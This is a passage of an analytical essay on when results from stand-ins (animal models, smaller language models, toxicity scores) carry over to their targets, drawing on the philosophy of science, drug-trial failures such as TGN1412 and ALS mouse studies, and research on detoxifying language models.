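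These examples are a good reason to distrust predictions based on mechanisms alone. Steel's method is less prone to this problem because it begins with an experiment that measures the outcome directly. The rats got cancer, and if aflatoxin had also triggered a protective process in them, the result would have included its effect. The method can still fail if a relevant process exists only in the target.

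An intervention can also change the mechanism. Trott recounts an example that Steel takes from the anthropologist James Scott, about an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbors. This reduced wages, as well as the feasts and harvest bonuses that landowners had used to secure their workers' loyalty. An accurate account of the village before the project would have been a poor guide to the village afterward. Training is this kind of intervention because it changes a model's weights, and with them the processes that produce its behavior. Researchers who traced a process before training have to check that it is still there afterward.

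Knowledge of mechanisms is more reliable as a reason to doubt an extrapolation than as a reason to accept one. Howick and colleagues give the example of benoxaprofen, a drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors had grounds for suspicion before anyone died. One well-understood difference can be enough to block an extrapolation, but permitting one takes much more, because a long list of similarities may still leave out the difference that matters.

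### Whether the circle returns

Howick and colleagues also argue that the extrapolation in the aflatoxin case is circular. Toxicologists needed a study of humans to establish that rats resemble humans in phase II, and Howick and colleagues think this study made the rats redundant. But they also object that the study used only human blood samples in the laboratory and did not measure clinical outcomes. If so, the study could not have shown by itself that aflatoxin gives people cancer, and the rats were still necessary. An extrapolation is circular only when the evidence from the target would be enough without the stand-in.

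Khosrowi's objection is more limited and harder to answer. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten aflatoxin and some had developed cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether aflatoxin, hepatitis B, or both had caused these cancers. Policymakers, by contrast, usually want to predict what will happen if they do something new.

Suppose that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do the same in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Statistics from the new region cannot show how many people would hang their nets, because nobody there has any. The government could find out by distributing some, but that would mean running the experiment it hoped to avoid.

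Khosrowi suggests looking for other kinds of evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. People may misjudge their future behavior or have reasons to misreport it, but their answers could still reveal a local habit of fishing with nets.

Most questions about new alignment methods are also predictive. If nobody has trained a frontier model with a method, the model's past behavior does not directly show how it will respond. Developers have an advantage over governments because they can train a copy of the model and discard it if the result is bad. When they can afford this, they do not have to extrapolate to that model, though they still have to extrapolate to models that do not exist yet.

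They may also be able to make the target more like the stand-in. Reiss attributes this strategy to the philosopher Francesco Guala, whose example is the US government's sale of broadcasting licenses in 1994. Economists had tested several sets of auction rules in the laboratory, and the government used the rules that had worked best. Russo reports that the results met expectations. AI developers also design their targets, so they can give a large model the same training data and procedure as the small one they experimented on. But they cannot remove the difference in size, which may be the one that matters.

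Guala and Steel are closer than their exchange might suggest. According to Russo, Steel granted that comparative process tracing is a form of reasoning by analogy, which is how Guala had described extrapolation. Guala at first required the stand-in to resemble the target in all relevant respects, but later required resemblance only in those that are relevant according to current knowledge. Researchers can meet this weaker requirement, but it brings back some of the problem with simple induction, because researchers in a field where little is known will have few respects to check.

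### Starting from the claim about the target

Reiss thinks the whole debate should start with the claim about the target and the evidence needed to establish it. Researchers instead like to establish a result in a system they can control and then ask how far it extends. Experiments on a stand-in might be part of the evidence Reiss asks for, but researchers would have no special reason to start with them.

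Part of Reiss's argument is that extrapolation is worthwhile only if *rq* > *p*. Here *p* is the probability that a claim about the target is true after researchers have studied the target directly by the best available method, *q* is the probability that the corresponding claim about the stand-in is true after an experiment, and *r* is the probability that the claim carries over. If *p* is 0.7 and *r* is a generous 0.85, *q* has to be above about 0.82.

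The condition is somewhat too strict. If *r* is the probability that the claim holds in the target given that it holds in the stand-in, then *rq* is the probability that it holds in both. It could also hold in the target alone, so the full probability may be higher. Researchers can also combine the two kinds of evidence instead of choosing between them. But the calculation shows why a rigorous experiment may reveal little about the target. Even if *q* is 1, the conclusion about the target may be no more probable than *r*, and a better experiment on the stand-in doesn't raise *r*.

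Reiss distinguishes support for a claim from warrant. Evidence supports a claim when we would expect to see that evidence if the claim were true. Researchers have warrant for the claim to the extent that they have also ruled out other explanations of the evidence.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer has observed that every known human carcinogen studied adequately in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. Reiss calls this a bridge principle. If a new substance causes cancer in humans, we should expect it to cause cancer in some animal, so a positive result in mice supports the claim that the substance causes cancer in humans, even if nobody has compared the mechanisms in mice and people. The result doesn't warrant that claim, however, because it doesn't rule out any alternatives.

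In other cases, animal experiments helped researchers rule out alternative explanations. Mice and rats exposed to vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, developed angiosarcoma of the liver, which gave researchers a specific cancer to look for in people. Doctors later found it in people exposed to the chemical. A higher rate of liver cancer in general could have had other causes, such as alcohol or hepatitis. The angiosarcoma cases were better evidence because the cancer is extremely rare, which made coincidence or another cause much less likely.

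Reiss's approach still requires some extrapolation, because the bridge principle generalizes from known carcinogens to new substances, and that step needs justification. The principle also doesn't specify how many substances cause cancer in some animal but are harmless to people. If nearly all substances did, a positive result in mice would be almost no evidence of a risk to people. The principle is more useful for ruling substances out, since a substance that causes no cancer in any species after thorough testing is probably not a human carcinogen.

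Still, the approach requires researchers to say what their stand-in is for. Suppose they want to know whether a training method will make a frontier model more honest. A toxicity experiment would support the claim that it will if methods that improve honesty generally reduce toxic output as well. Researchers could check whether this holds for methods they have already tried. Even if it did, they would have to rule out that the method had only taught the model to avoid certain words.

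### A formula for changes of setting

When researchers know how two populations differ and have measured the effect separately in each relevant group, they can calculate the effect in the target population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is legitimate. They complain that scientists prefer listing threats to a generalization over stating the assumptions that would permit it, because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism.

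Their example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in every age group. We want to know its effect in New York City, where people are older on average. The calculation is

*P*∗(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*∗(*z*).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is a treatment, *y* is an outcome, and *z* is an age group.
- do(*x*) means that somebody assigns the treatment, as in a randomized trial. Observing people who chose it is different, because older people may seek treatment more often.
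- *P* stands for probabilities in Los Angeles, and *P*∗ for probabilities in New York.
- *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is the probability of the outcome among people in Los Angeles in age group *z* who are assigned the treatment.
- *P*∗(*z*) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group.
- Σ_z means that we add up the products for all age groups.

The result, *P*∗(*y* | do(*x*)), is the probability of the outcome if everyone in New York received the treatment. To calculate it, we need an experiment in Los Angeles, but from New York we need only the ages of the population.

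For a language model, *z* could be the kind of task. In a hypothetical example, researchers train a model to produce fewer bad outputs and test it in chat and in tool use, where it operates other software. Chat makes up 95% of the requests in their experiment but only 30% in deployment.

| | Bad outputs without the training | Bad outputs with the training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
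| Tool use | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| Experiment (95% chat) | 11.65% | 3.05% | 8.6 points |
| Deployment (30% chat) | 7.1% | 3.7% | 3.4 points |

The average reduction in the experiment is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.6 points. In deployment it is 0.30 × 9 + 0.70 × 1 = 3.4 points, whereas simple induction would have predicted 8.6. The training works as well as before on each kind of task, but the average benefit falls by more than half because the mix of tasks has changed.

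The calculation depends on several assumptions. The two settings must share the same causal structure, and the effect on each kind of task must be the same in both. Researchers must have measured the mix of tasks in deployment, and the training must not change that mix. More generally, once we know the kind of task and whether the model received the training, the setting must make no further difference to the outcome. If this last condition holds, the kind of task is what Pearl and Bareinboim call an S-admissible variable.

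Suppose researchers had sorted requests by length instead, because requests for tool use tend to be long. If users in deployment also have long chats, the long requests there are a different mix of tool use and chat, and the effect measured on long requests no longer applies. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills as a proxy for age. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result needs no adjustment. If their skills differ because their ages do, the treatment may work differently in New York, and the result can't be applied there without adjustment. We can't distinguish these cases using only data on treatment, outcome and language skills, so we have to know something about the causes.

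The formula also fails if the training affects *z*. For example, a model that can choose when to use tools might use them less after training. We would then have to replace *P*∗(*z*) with *P*∗(*z* | do(*x*)), the mix of tasks that would exist after the training. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a medical version of this problem. Doctors use an easily measured quantity, such as cholesterol, to predict heart disease. Once cholesterol has proved to be a good predictor, drug companies look for ways to lower it directly. This changes the distribution of cholesterol levels, so researchers have to assess the effect of a drug again.

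Khosrowi explains that populations can differ in how common each condition is, in how strongly a condition changes the effect, and in which causes operate at all. Reweighting corrects only for the first of these. In a simple version of Khosrowi's equation, the effect of the treatment is β + γ*W*, where *W* measures the condition, β is the effect when *W* is zero, and γ is how much the effect grows with *W*. If *W* is the share of chat in the invented example, β is 1 and γ is 8, which gives an average benefit of 8.6 points in the experiment and 3.4 in deployment. But this assumes that β and γ are the same in both settings. If the tools in deployment were more powerful, and the training increased bad outputs in tool use by 2 points instead of reducing them by 1, the average benefit in deployment would be only 1.3 points. Researchers need evidence about tool use in deployment to check for this,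 and that requirement may bring back the extrapolator's circle.

### Why a change of phenomenon needs something else

The formula has the same outcome, *y*, on both sides. It uses the measured effect of training on one kind of bad output to predict the effect on the same kind of output in another setting. If *y* is toxic language, every input is about toxic language, and no choice of weights will turn these inputs into a prediction about dishonest advice.

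We could try to avoid this problem by treating the kind of misbehavior as another value of *z*, alongside the kind of task. To use the formula, we would then need the effect of the training on dishonesty, which the experiment did not measure. Similarly, we could not use the Los Angeles trial to estimate the effect for an age group that had no members in it. We would have to measure the effect on dishonesty in another experiment or infer it from a causal claim that connects dishonesty with toxic language.

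Such a claim might be that both behaviors depend on a common stage inside the model, and that the training changes this stage. Comparative process tracing helps less here than it did with rats and humans. In that case, both processes ended in cancer, so comparing them just before the end could also account for the earlier stages. Toxic language and dishonest advice are different outcomes, so any stage they share comes further back, before their paths separate. Researchers would have to show that the training acts before that separation. Training that only makes slurs less likely acts after it, so it could eliminate toxic language and leave dishonesty unchanged.

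## Three kinds of validity and the failures of animal models

Psychiatric researchers who experiment on animals often have to study both a different species and a different phenomenon from the ones they want to understand. A dog that has stopped trying to avoid electric shocks resembles a depressed person in some ways, but it can't report feeling hopeless, and its condition may not be depression. Researchers therefore needed explicit standards for judging animal models.

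They usually rely on three criteria that Paul Willner proposed in 1984 for animal models of depression:

- A model has face validity if it looks like the condition, for example because the animals have the same symptoms as patients.
- It has construct validity if it has the same cause or structure as the condition, so that researchers are measuring what they claim to measure.
- It has predictive validity if what works in the model also works in patients.

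These criteria are popular, but *Logical fallacies in animal model research* points out that no standard for a valid animal model is universally accepted and that criteria vary from study to study.

### One kind of validity without the others

In *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, Van den Berg (2022) explains how Willner applied the criteria to learned helplessness. In the original experiment, Martin Seligman gave some dogs shocks they could not escape. When escape later became possible, these dogs passively accepted the shocks. According to one theory, people become depressed because they believe they are helpless, so researchers took the dogs as a model of depression.

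For predictive validity, Willner wanted a model to respond to every drug that works in patients, across diverse types of antidepressant, and to no drug that doesn't. More potent drugs should also have stronger effects in the model. Learned helplessness does well by this standard. Various antidepressants reversed it, and drugs that do not help depressed patients had no effect, although researchers had not tested all of them. The antidepressants were too similar in potency to test whether more potent drugs had stronger effects.

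Its face validity is less clear. Helpless animals have many symptoms like those of depressed people, but Willner also wanted the symptoms to be specific to depression and to occur together in some group of patients. Learned helplessness is also associated with other psychiatric disorders, and it does not clearly match any group of depressed patients.

Construct validity requires researchers to show that the animal's behavior corresponds to some feature of the disorder, and that this feature has an established connection with the disorder. Harry Harlow's group separated four infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers. The infants screeched and ran about, then became inactive, much like the children John Bowlby had observed who were separated from their mothers during a hospital stay. The symptoms were similar and presumably had the same cause, so the monkeys could be an excellent model of separated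 children. They could still be a poor model of depressed adults, because researchers did not agree on how the childhood condition relates to adult depression, and some doubted that separation from a loved one is a significant cause of it.

A stand-in can also have predictive validity alone. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* (2026) describes rodent tests for depression that depend on behaviors people do not show. These tests have no face validity, and researchers accept them mainly because existing antidepressants reverse the behaviors. That reversal does not show that the behaviors have the same cause as depression. The tests may still be useful for finding more drugs that work like the existing ones. If a drug works differently, researchers will not know whether the test was right about it until they try it in patients.

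Willner's criteria all concern whether findings in animals apply to patients. Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, observe that since the 1960s, researchers who propose such criteria have paid more attention to this question and less to internal validity, which is whether the animal experiment itself was sound. An animal model can meet all three of Willner's criteria and still give a wrong answer if the experimenter uses too few animals.

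### Three reasons for the same disappointment

Suppose a drug seems to extend the lives of sick mice and then does nothing for patients. There are at least three possible explanations:

1. The drug did not work in the mice either. The apparent benefit came from chance or a flaw in the experiment. The remedy is a better experiment on mice.
2. The drug worked in the mice, but mice and people differ at some stage that matters. In Ankeny and Leonelli's terms, the researchers overestimated the scope of the result. They need to find that stage and compare the two species there.
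3. The mice had a different disease from the patients, so the researchers had the wrong target. They need a different model, or they should limit their claim to patients who have the disease that the mice have.

The failed trial looks the same in each case, so researchers need further evidence about what went wrong before they can choose a remedy. The remedy for one problem can be useless against another. For example, a larger study gives more precise measurements, but this doesn't help if it studies the wrong disease.

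### TGN1412: safe in monkeys, dangerous in people

TGN1412 is an antibody that the German company TeGenero developed to treat leukemia and autoimmune disease. It binds to CD28, a protein on the surface of T cells, which direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally needs signals through both its main receptor and CD28 to become fully active, but TGN1412 can activate T cells through CD28 alone. In rats, an equivalent antibody multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and relieved autoimmune disease.

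TeGenero then tested TGN1412 in cynomolgus monkeys. St. Clair (2008), in *The calm after the cytokine storm*, reports that the monkeys received four weekly doses of either 5 or 50 milligrams per kilogram. The higher dose moderately raised the levels of three cytokines, signaling proteins that immune cells release, and did no apparent harm. For the first trial in people, TeGenero chose a dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times lower than the higher monkey dose.

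On March 13, 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received this dose and two received a placebo, at intervals of ten minutes. Within 90 minutes, all six who received the drug developed a severe inflammatory reaction, as their immune systems released huge amounts of cytokines. Within a day they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, but *Living in LALA land* (2024) notes that some had permanent injuries. Regulators found no contamination and no error in manufacturing or dosing. St. Clair argues that a longer wait after the first infusion would have spared the other five.

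*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (Waibler, Sender and colleagues, 2008) reports that the parts of the CD28 protein outside and inside the cell are the same in humans and macaques. Yet TGN1412 set off a long-lasting calcium signal in human T cells and not in monkey T cells. A difference in CD28 itself had at first seemed likely to explain the different responses, and St. Clair mistakenly wrote that the human and macaque versions differ by four amino acids, including one where the antibody binds.

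The most important difference seems to be which cells carry CD28. Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016), in *From TGN1412 to TAB08*, credit Richard Stebbings's group with discovering that effector memory T cells, which react quickly to threats the body has met before, lose CD28 in cynomolgus monkeys. Human cells of this type keep it and produced the cytokines that made the volunteers ill. In terms of comparative process tracing, the species matched at the stage where the antibody binds to CD28 but differed in which cells the antibody could bind to.

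This also explains why the large safety margin did not help. Dividing the dose by 500 protects people who are more sensitive than monkeys to the same process. But the harmful process could hardly start in the monkeys, so testing even an enormous dose on them could not show what dose would start it in people.

St. Clair found no information in the pre-trial evidence about the drug's effects on human T cells. Tests on human cells could have given a warning, but the obvious test, on fresh blood cells, would probably have missed the danger. T cells receive constant weak signals from contact with other cells in the body's tissues, and they lose these signals while they circulate in the blood. *Cell contact-dependent priming and Fc interaction with CD32+ immune cells* (2014) reports that fresh human blood cells responded only moderately to TGN1412, but produced cytokines vigorously after researchers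 restored tissue-like conditions. A model from the right species can therefore still mislead if it is in the wrong state. This may not be the full explanation, since *Living in LALA land* suggests that researchers underestimated the role of receptors that bind the other end of the antibody.

The new understanding of the mechanism led to a better test. Tyrsin and colleagues grew blood cells at high density for two days, which restores their sensitivity, and then looked for doses that activate regulatory T cells without releasing inflammatory cytokines. In a new trial, doses started at a thousandth of the 2006 dose and rose to about 7% of it. The volunteers released no inflammatory cytokines, and at the highest doses they released a cytokine typical of regulatory T cells. Most of the team worked for or advised the drug's new owner and so had an interest in the treatment looking promising, but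 a second cytokine storm would have been hard to overlook.

In rats and mice, too, the drug had activated regulatory T cells at lower doses than other T cells. So the rodents were useful for predicting the drug's intended effect but not its danger.

### ALS drugs: results that were false in the mouse

The TGN1412 results were at least true of monkeys. In mouse studies of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, many results were probably wrong even about the mice.

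Some families with ALS carry a mutation in the SOD1 gene. Researchers made a mouse model by inserting 23 copies of the mutated human gene. *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model* (Scott, Kranz and colleagues, 2008) reports that at least 50 publications described treatments that extended the lives of these mice, but only one of the drugs, riluzole, had also proved effective in patients.

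Scott and colleagues analyzed data on 5,429 of the mice to find out how much survival varied for reasons unrelated to treatment. Sex and litter both mattered. Some mice also lost copies of the added gene, which made their disease milder, and others died of unrelated causes. In a small study that did not control for these differences, researchers could easily mistake one of them for an effect of the drug. When Scott and colleagues then retested eight of the drugs, including riluzole, in larger and better controlled experiments, none extended survival. They concluded that most of the published effects were probably noise.

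A simple calculation shows how litters can cause this problem. Littermates tend to have similar lifespans, so a second mouse from the same litter adds less information than a mouse from a new one. If a researcher gives a drug to *n* mice from litters of size *m*, and the correlation between littermates' lifespans is ρ, the mice provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent mice. Take ten mice from two litters of five, with an invented correlation of 0.3. They are worth 10/2.2, or about 4.5 independent mice. An analysis that counts them as ten will find "significant" effects of useless drugs too often. If laboratories then publish mostly their positive results, the literature can fill up with drugs that do nothing.

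*Make mouse studies work* (Perrin, 2014) reports that over the previous decade, about a dozen experimental treatments for ALS had reached human trials after succeeding in an established animal model. All but one failed, and that one had only marginal survival benefits. Perrin's organization, the ALS Therapy Development Institute, had by then tested more than 100 potential drugs in an established mouse model. Many of them had slowed the disease in other laboratories' published studies of the same model, but none did so in the institute's tests. Scott and colleagues' retests also came from this institute, so these are not independent replications, though one laboratory's habits are unlikely to explain so many negative results.

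Poor experiments may not be the whole problem. *Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model*, which reports another drug that did not work, argues that chance and a bias toward publishing positive results are unlikely to explain why so many drugs showed some benefit in these mice but none succeeded in patients. It proposes instead that the mice may be a good model of ALS caused by SOD1 mutations but not of other inherited forms, or of sporadic ALS, which occurs without a family history. It also suggests that mice with changes in another gene, TDP43, might represent most patients better.

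Both explanations could be right. If the mice represent only one form of ALS, better experiments would remove the false results without producing drugs for patients with other forms. Riluzole is some evidence for this, since it helps patients but did not help the mice in the retest. Willner would call that an error of omission. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from a single drug whose small effect is easy to miss. It still makes sense to improve the experiments first, because researchers can't tell whether the mice predict which drugs work in patients until they know which drugs work in the mice.

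### Mouse inflammation: two questions about the same data

The two sides in the dispute over mouse models of inflammation agreed on the measurements. In 2013 Seok and colleagues compared how gene activity changes in people and in mice after burns, after other injuries, and in response to endotoxin, a bacterial poison. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations* (2013), a commentary on the study, reports that the correlation between the changes in about 5,000 human genes and those in the corresponding mouse genes was "virtually absent". The commentary concludes that mice cannot predict human responses in these conditions and that there is no reason to expect better in other fields, which is a large extrapolation from a few conditions to all of medicine.

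In 2015 Takao and Miyakawa analyzed the same data and concluded that the mouse responses greatly resemble the human ones. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* traces the disagreement to the choice of genes. Seok and colleagues had used genes whose activity changed in people, whether or not it changed in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa used genes whose activity changed significantly in both.

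Suppose injury changes the activity of 1,000 genes in people and 600 in mice. Of these genes, 200 change in both species, and 180 of those change in the same direction. The mice then reproduce 18% of the human response (180 of 1,000), while 90% of the genes that change in both species agree in direction (180 of 200). The second figure excludes the 800 genes that change only in people, so it omits most of the human response that mice fail to reproduce. It is still informative, because only about half of the 200 genes would agree by chance.

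Extrapolating from mice to people depends on a different figure, the share of genes that change in mice that also change the same way in people. In this example it is 30%, or 180 of 600 genes. Neither way of choosing genes provides this figure directly.

*Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* (2016) blames the contradiction on a lack of standard methods and on subjective decisions about which genes to include. It proposes comparing whole sets of related genes instead. This makes it harder to pick genes that give a preferred answer, but researchers still have to decide which sets matter for the treatment they are studying. *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model* (2022) supports the more favorable view. It reports that when mouse cells were exposed to a bacterial toxin, unusually many of the affected genes were linked to inflammation and sepsis, a life-threatening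 reaction to infection.

None of this establishes whether drugs that work in mice will work in patients. Similar gene activity is at best evidence of construct validity, and establishing predictive validity requires treatment results. *Evidence-Based Translation for the Genomic Responses of Murine Models* reports that more than 150 clinical trials of agents developed in animals have failed to suppress inflammation in severely injured patients. It attributes these failures partly to differences in gene activity between the species. But the failures alone cannot confirm this explanation, because the trials would also have failed if the mouse results were false or the mice's injuries didn't match the patients'.

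### How researchers choose animals, and what they get right

Researchers rarely choose an animal because it best represents their target. Kaplan (2025), in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists mostly choose for cost, convenience and historical convention. Kaplan worries especially about organisms borrowed from another field because they did well there and come with methods and infrastructure. An organism's success in genetics is little evidence that its brain resembles other brains. Kaplan concludes that many neuroscience studies are a weak basis for extrapolation, and recommends paying more attention to evolution and comparisons between species when choosing organisms.

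That should improve the choice of organism, but a close relative can still be a poor model. Green (2024), in *Animal Models of Human Disease*, gives the example of chimpanzees, whose protein-coding genes overlap with ours by about 99%. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers infected chimpanzees with HIV and found that they did not develop the symptoms of AIDS seen in people. The researchers turned to other models, including macaques with a related virus and mice genetically altered to have more human-like immune responses, and each gave a partial understanding of the disease. Yet chimpanzees were important in developing vaccines, including for hepatitis, so a species that is a poor model of one viral disease can still be a good model of another.

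Animal research has other successes, including the work on aflatoxin and vinyl chloride. A long list of failed trials can make a useful model look worthless. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs would work in patients, and that an animal test passes 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. It will pass 8 drugs that work and 99 that don't, so about 93% of the drugs in human trials will fail. But a drug that passes the test has a 7.5% chance of working, compared with 1% for a drug picked at random from the original candidates. To judge a model fairly, researchers would also need to know how many of the drugs it rejected would have worked. They seldom find out, because drugs that fail in animals rarely reach patients.

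Green reports that experts who try to explain the failures fall into two main camps. One blames poor experimental design and wants better animal studies, and the other wants to replace animals with methods such as cultures of human cells. The ALS retests support the first camp, at least for that disease. TGN1412 doesn't clearly support the second, because ordinary cultures of human blood cells would have missed the danger too.

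Psychiatric researchers have also dealt with models of the wrong condition by claiming less for them. Van den Berg writes that some researchers in the mid-20th century hoped for an animal that would represent a whole syndrome, as psychiatry's diagnostic manual defined it. In the 1990s and 2000s, findings in genetics and criticism of the manual undermined this ideal, and researchers began to model components of disorders instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of poor working memory, which researchers can measure in several species when they study schizophrenia or autism. Such a component is much easier to reproduce in a mouse than schizophrenia is, but its connection to the disorder often remains uncertain.

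## Toxicity as a stand-in for values

Toxic language is a component of bad behavior, much as poor working memory is a component of schizophrenia. Researchers have studied toxic language long enough for us to examine in some detail how it relates to other bad behavior.

### What a toxicity score measures

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that many later experiments use. The test uses 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, each cut in half. A language model continues the first half, and Perspective API, a tool run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores the continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In the paper, a continuation counts as toxic if it scores at least 0.5.

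Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded how often at least one was toxic. For GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, this happened with 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. For GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, the figures were 87% and 50%. OpenAI had designed GPT-3's training text to resemble GPT-2's, and Gehman and colleagues suggest that models acquire toxicity from the text they learn from. Extrapolating from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have worked for toxicity in models that only continue text.

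The figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. If every continuation is toxic with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is

1 − (1 − *p*)^25.

A result of 48% then corresponds to a *p* of 2.6%. A training method that halved *p* would reduce the result to about 28%, so it would appear to remove less than half of the problem.

It is also unclear what a single score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that a share *q* of the texts in some other collection is toxic, and that the texts otherwise resemble Jigsaw's. A score of *s* then corresponds to a probability of

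*sq* / (*sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)).

If half the texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic. That chance falls to 32% if 5% of the texts are toxic, and to about 4% if 0.5% are. So as a method makes toxic texts rarer, a high score becomes weaker evidence that a text is toxic.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern. The researchers tried several ways of detoxifying a 1.4-billion-parameter model, such as removing toxic documents from its training data and discarding toxic outputs. Combining these two reduced the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 44% to 1%. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity on average. But after the strongest measures, the raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 for toxicity to be harmless. For the model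 with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Such errors can damage the model as well as the measurement. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) detoxified GPT-2 medium (about 355 million parameters) and measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method, applied strongly, raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on white-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

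Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labeled comments these methods rely on. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so a classifier learns to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity. If fair treatment is one of the values developers want, these models got worse on that value while their toxicity scores improved.

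Those experiments are five years old and used weak models, but researchers kept using the same tool, Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that 61 use it to evaluate language models and 29 use it to filter training data. When developers use it for both purposes, its mistakes are hard to notice. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic and the filter removes it from the training data, a model that never learned the dialect will still get a good score from Perspective.

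Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%, and the order of 37 language models in a published toxicity ranking changed. In the scores, this update would look much like a training method that halved toxicity. It doesn't affect an experiment that scores the models it compares at the same time, but it makes many comparisons between papers invalid.

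Perspective works well in fewer settings than it is used in. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It was also poor at identifying incivility in tweets by members of Congress, even though incivility is much closer to toxicity than honesty is. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its competitors are not necessarily better.

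Researchers will soon have to switch to one of them. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to reproduce or check old scores by scoring the same text again. The most common open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on comments that Jigsaw had released, so its scores reflect much the same notion of toxicity.

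### An early attempt to read values from toxicity

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), two researchers at OpenAI, counted a lower toxicity score as one sign that they had taught a model values. They chose eight categories of sensitive topics and wrote down the position they wanted a model to take on each, such as opposing unhealthy standards of beauty. They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 80 questions with carefully written answers. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and ten addressed areas where the model had done badly. The answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" explains that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

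Solaiman and Dennison evaluated the models in three ways. They averaged four of Perspective's scores, for toxicity, severe toxicity, threats and insults. They had people rate from 1 to 5 how well each answer matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. They looked at the words the models used most often to describe people of different genders, religions and races. Toxicity fell and the ratings rose, and both improvements were greatest in the largest models.

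In these models, toxicity changed along with the values that Solaiman and Dennison chose, as a good indicator should. But they also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that were not selected for any position on the sensitive topics. Toxicity fell in the control models too, though by less. A toxicity score can therefore improve without any training in values, perhaps because the model has learned to write like an encyclopedia.

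The descriptive words were less encouraging. The original models' top words for women included "Mom" and a slur. After training, they included "Independent", but also "Tomboy", and some of the smaller models still associated Muslims with terrorism. A toxicity score will miss the many stereotypes that are worded politely. It would also miss a model that politely recommended starvation diets to a teenager, although the human raters would probably give that answer a 1.

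Solaiman and Dennison warned that toxicity scores miss nuance and are biased against some groups, so they hired raters. Their evidence about values comes mainly from those ratings, and the toxicity score adds little. The score would matter more to someone without ratings, but that person couldn't distinguish the effects of value training from those of training on Wikipedia.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

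A falling toxicity score doesn't show what has changed inside a model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* investigated what DPO changed in GPT-2 medium. To follow the experiment, we need to know roughly how the model's neurons affect its output.

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers. As it processes a text, it keeps a running list of numbers, *x*, and each layer adds to this list. After the last layer, the model uses the list to compute how likely each possible next token is. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons, and neuron *i* adds

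*f*(*k_i* · *x*) *v_i*.

Here the weights *k_i* determine what the neuron responds to, and the weights *v_i* determine what it adds. The function *f* turns the match between *k_i* and *x* into an activation, the strength with which the neuron adds *v_i*. If *v_i* makes swear words more likely, training can stop the neuron from producing them either by changing *v_i* or by changing *x* so that the neuron is less active.

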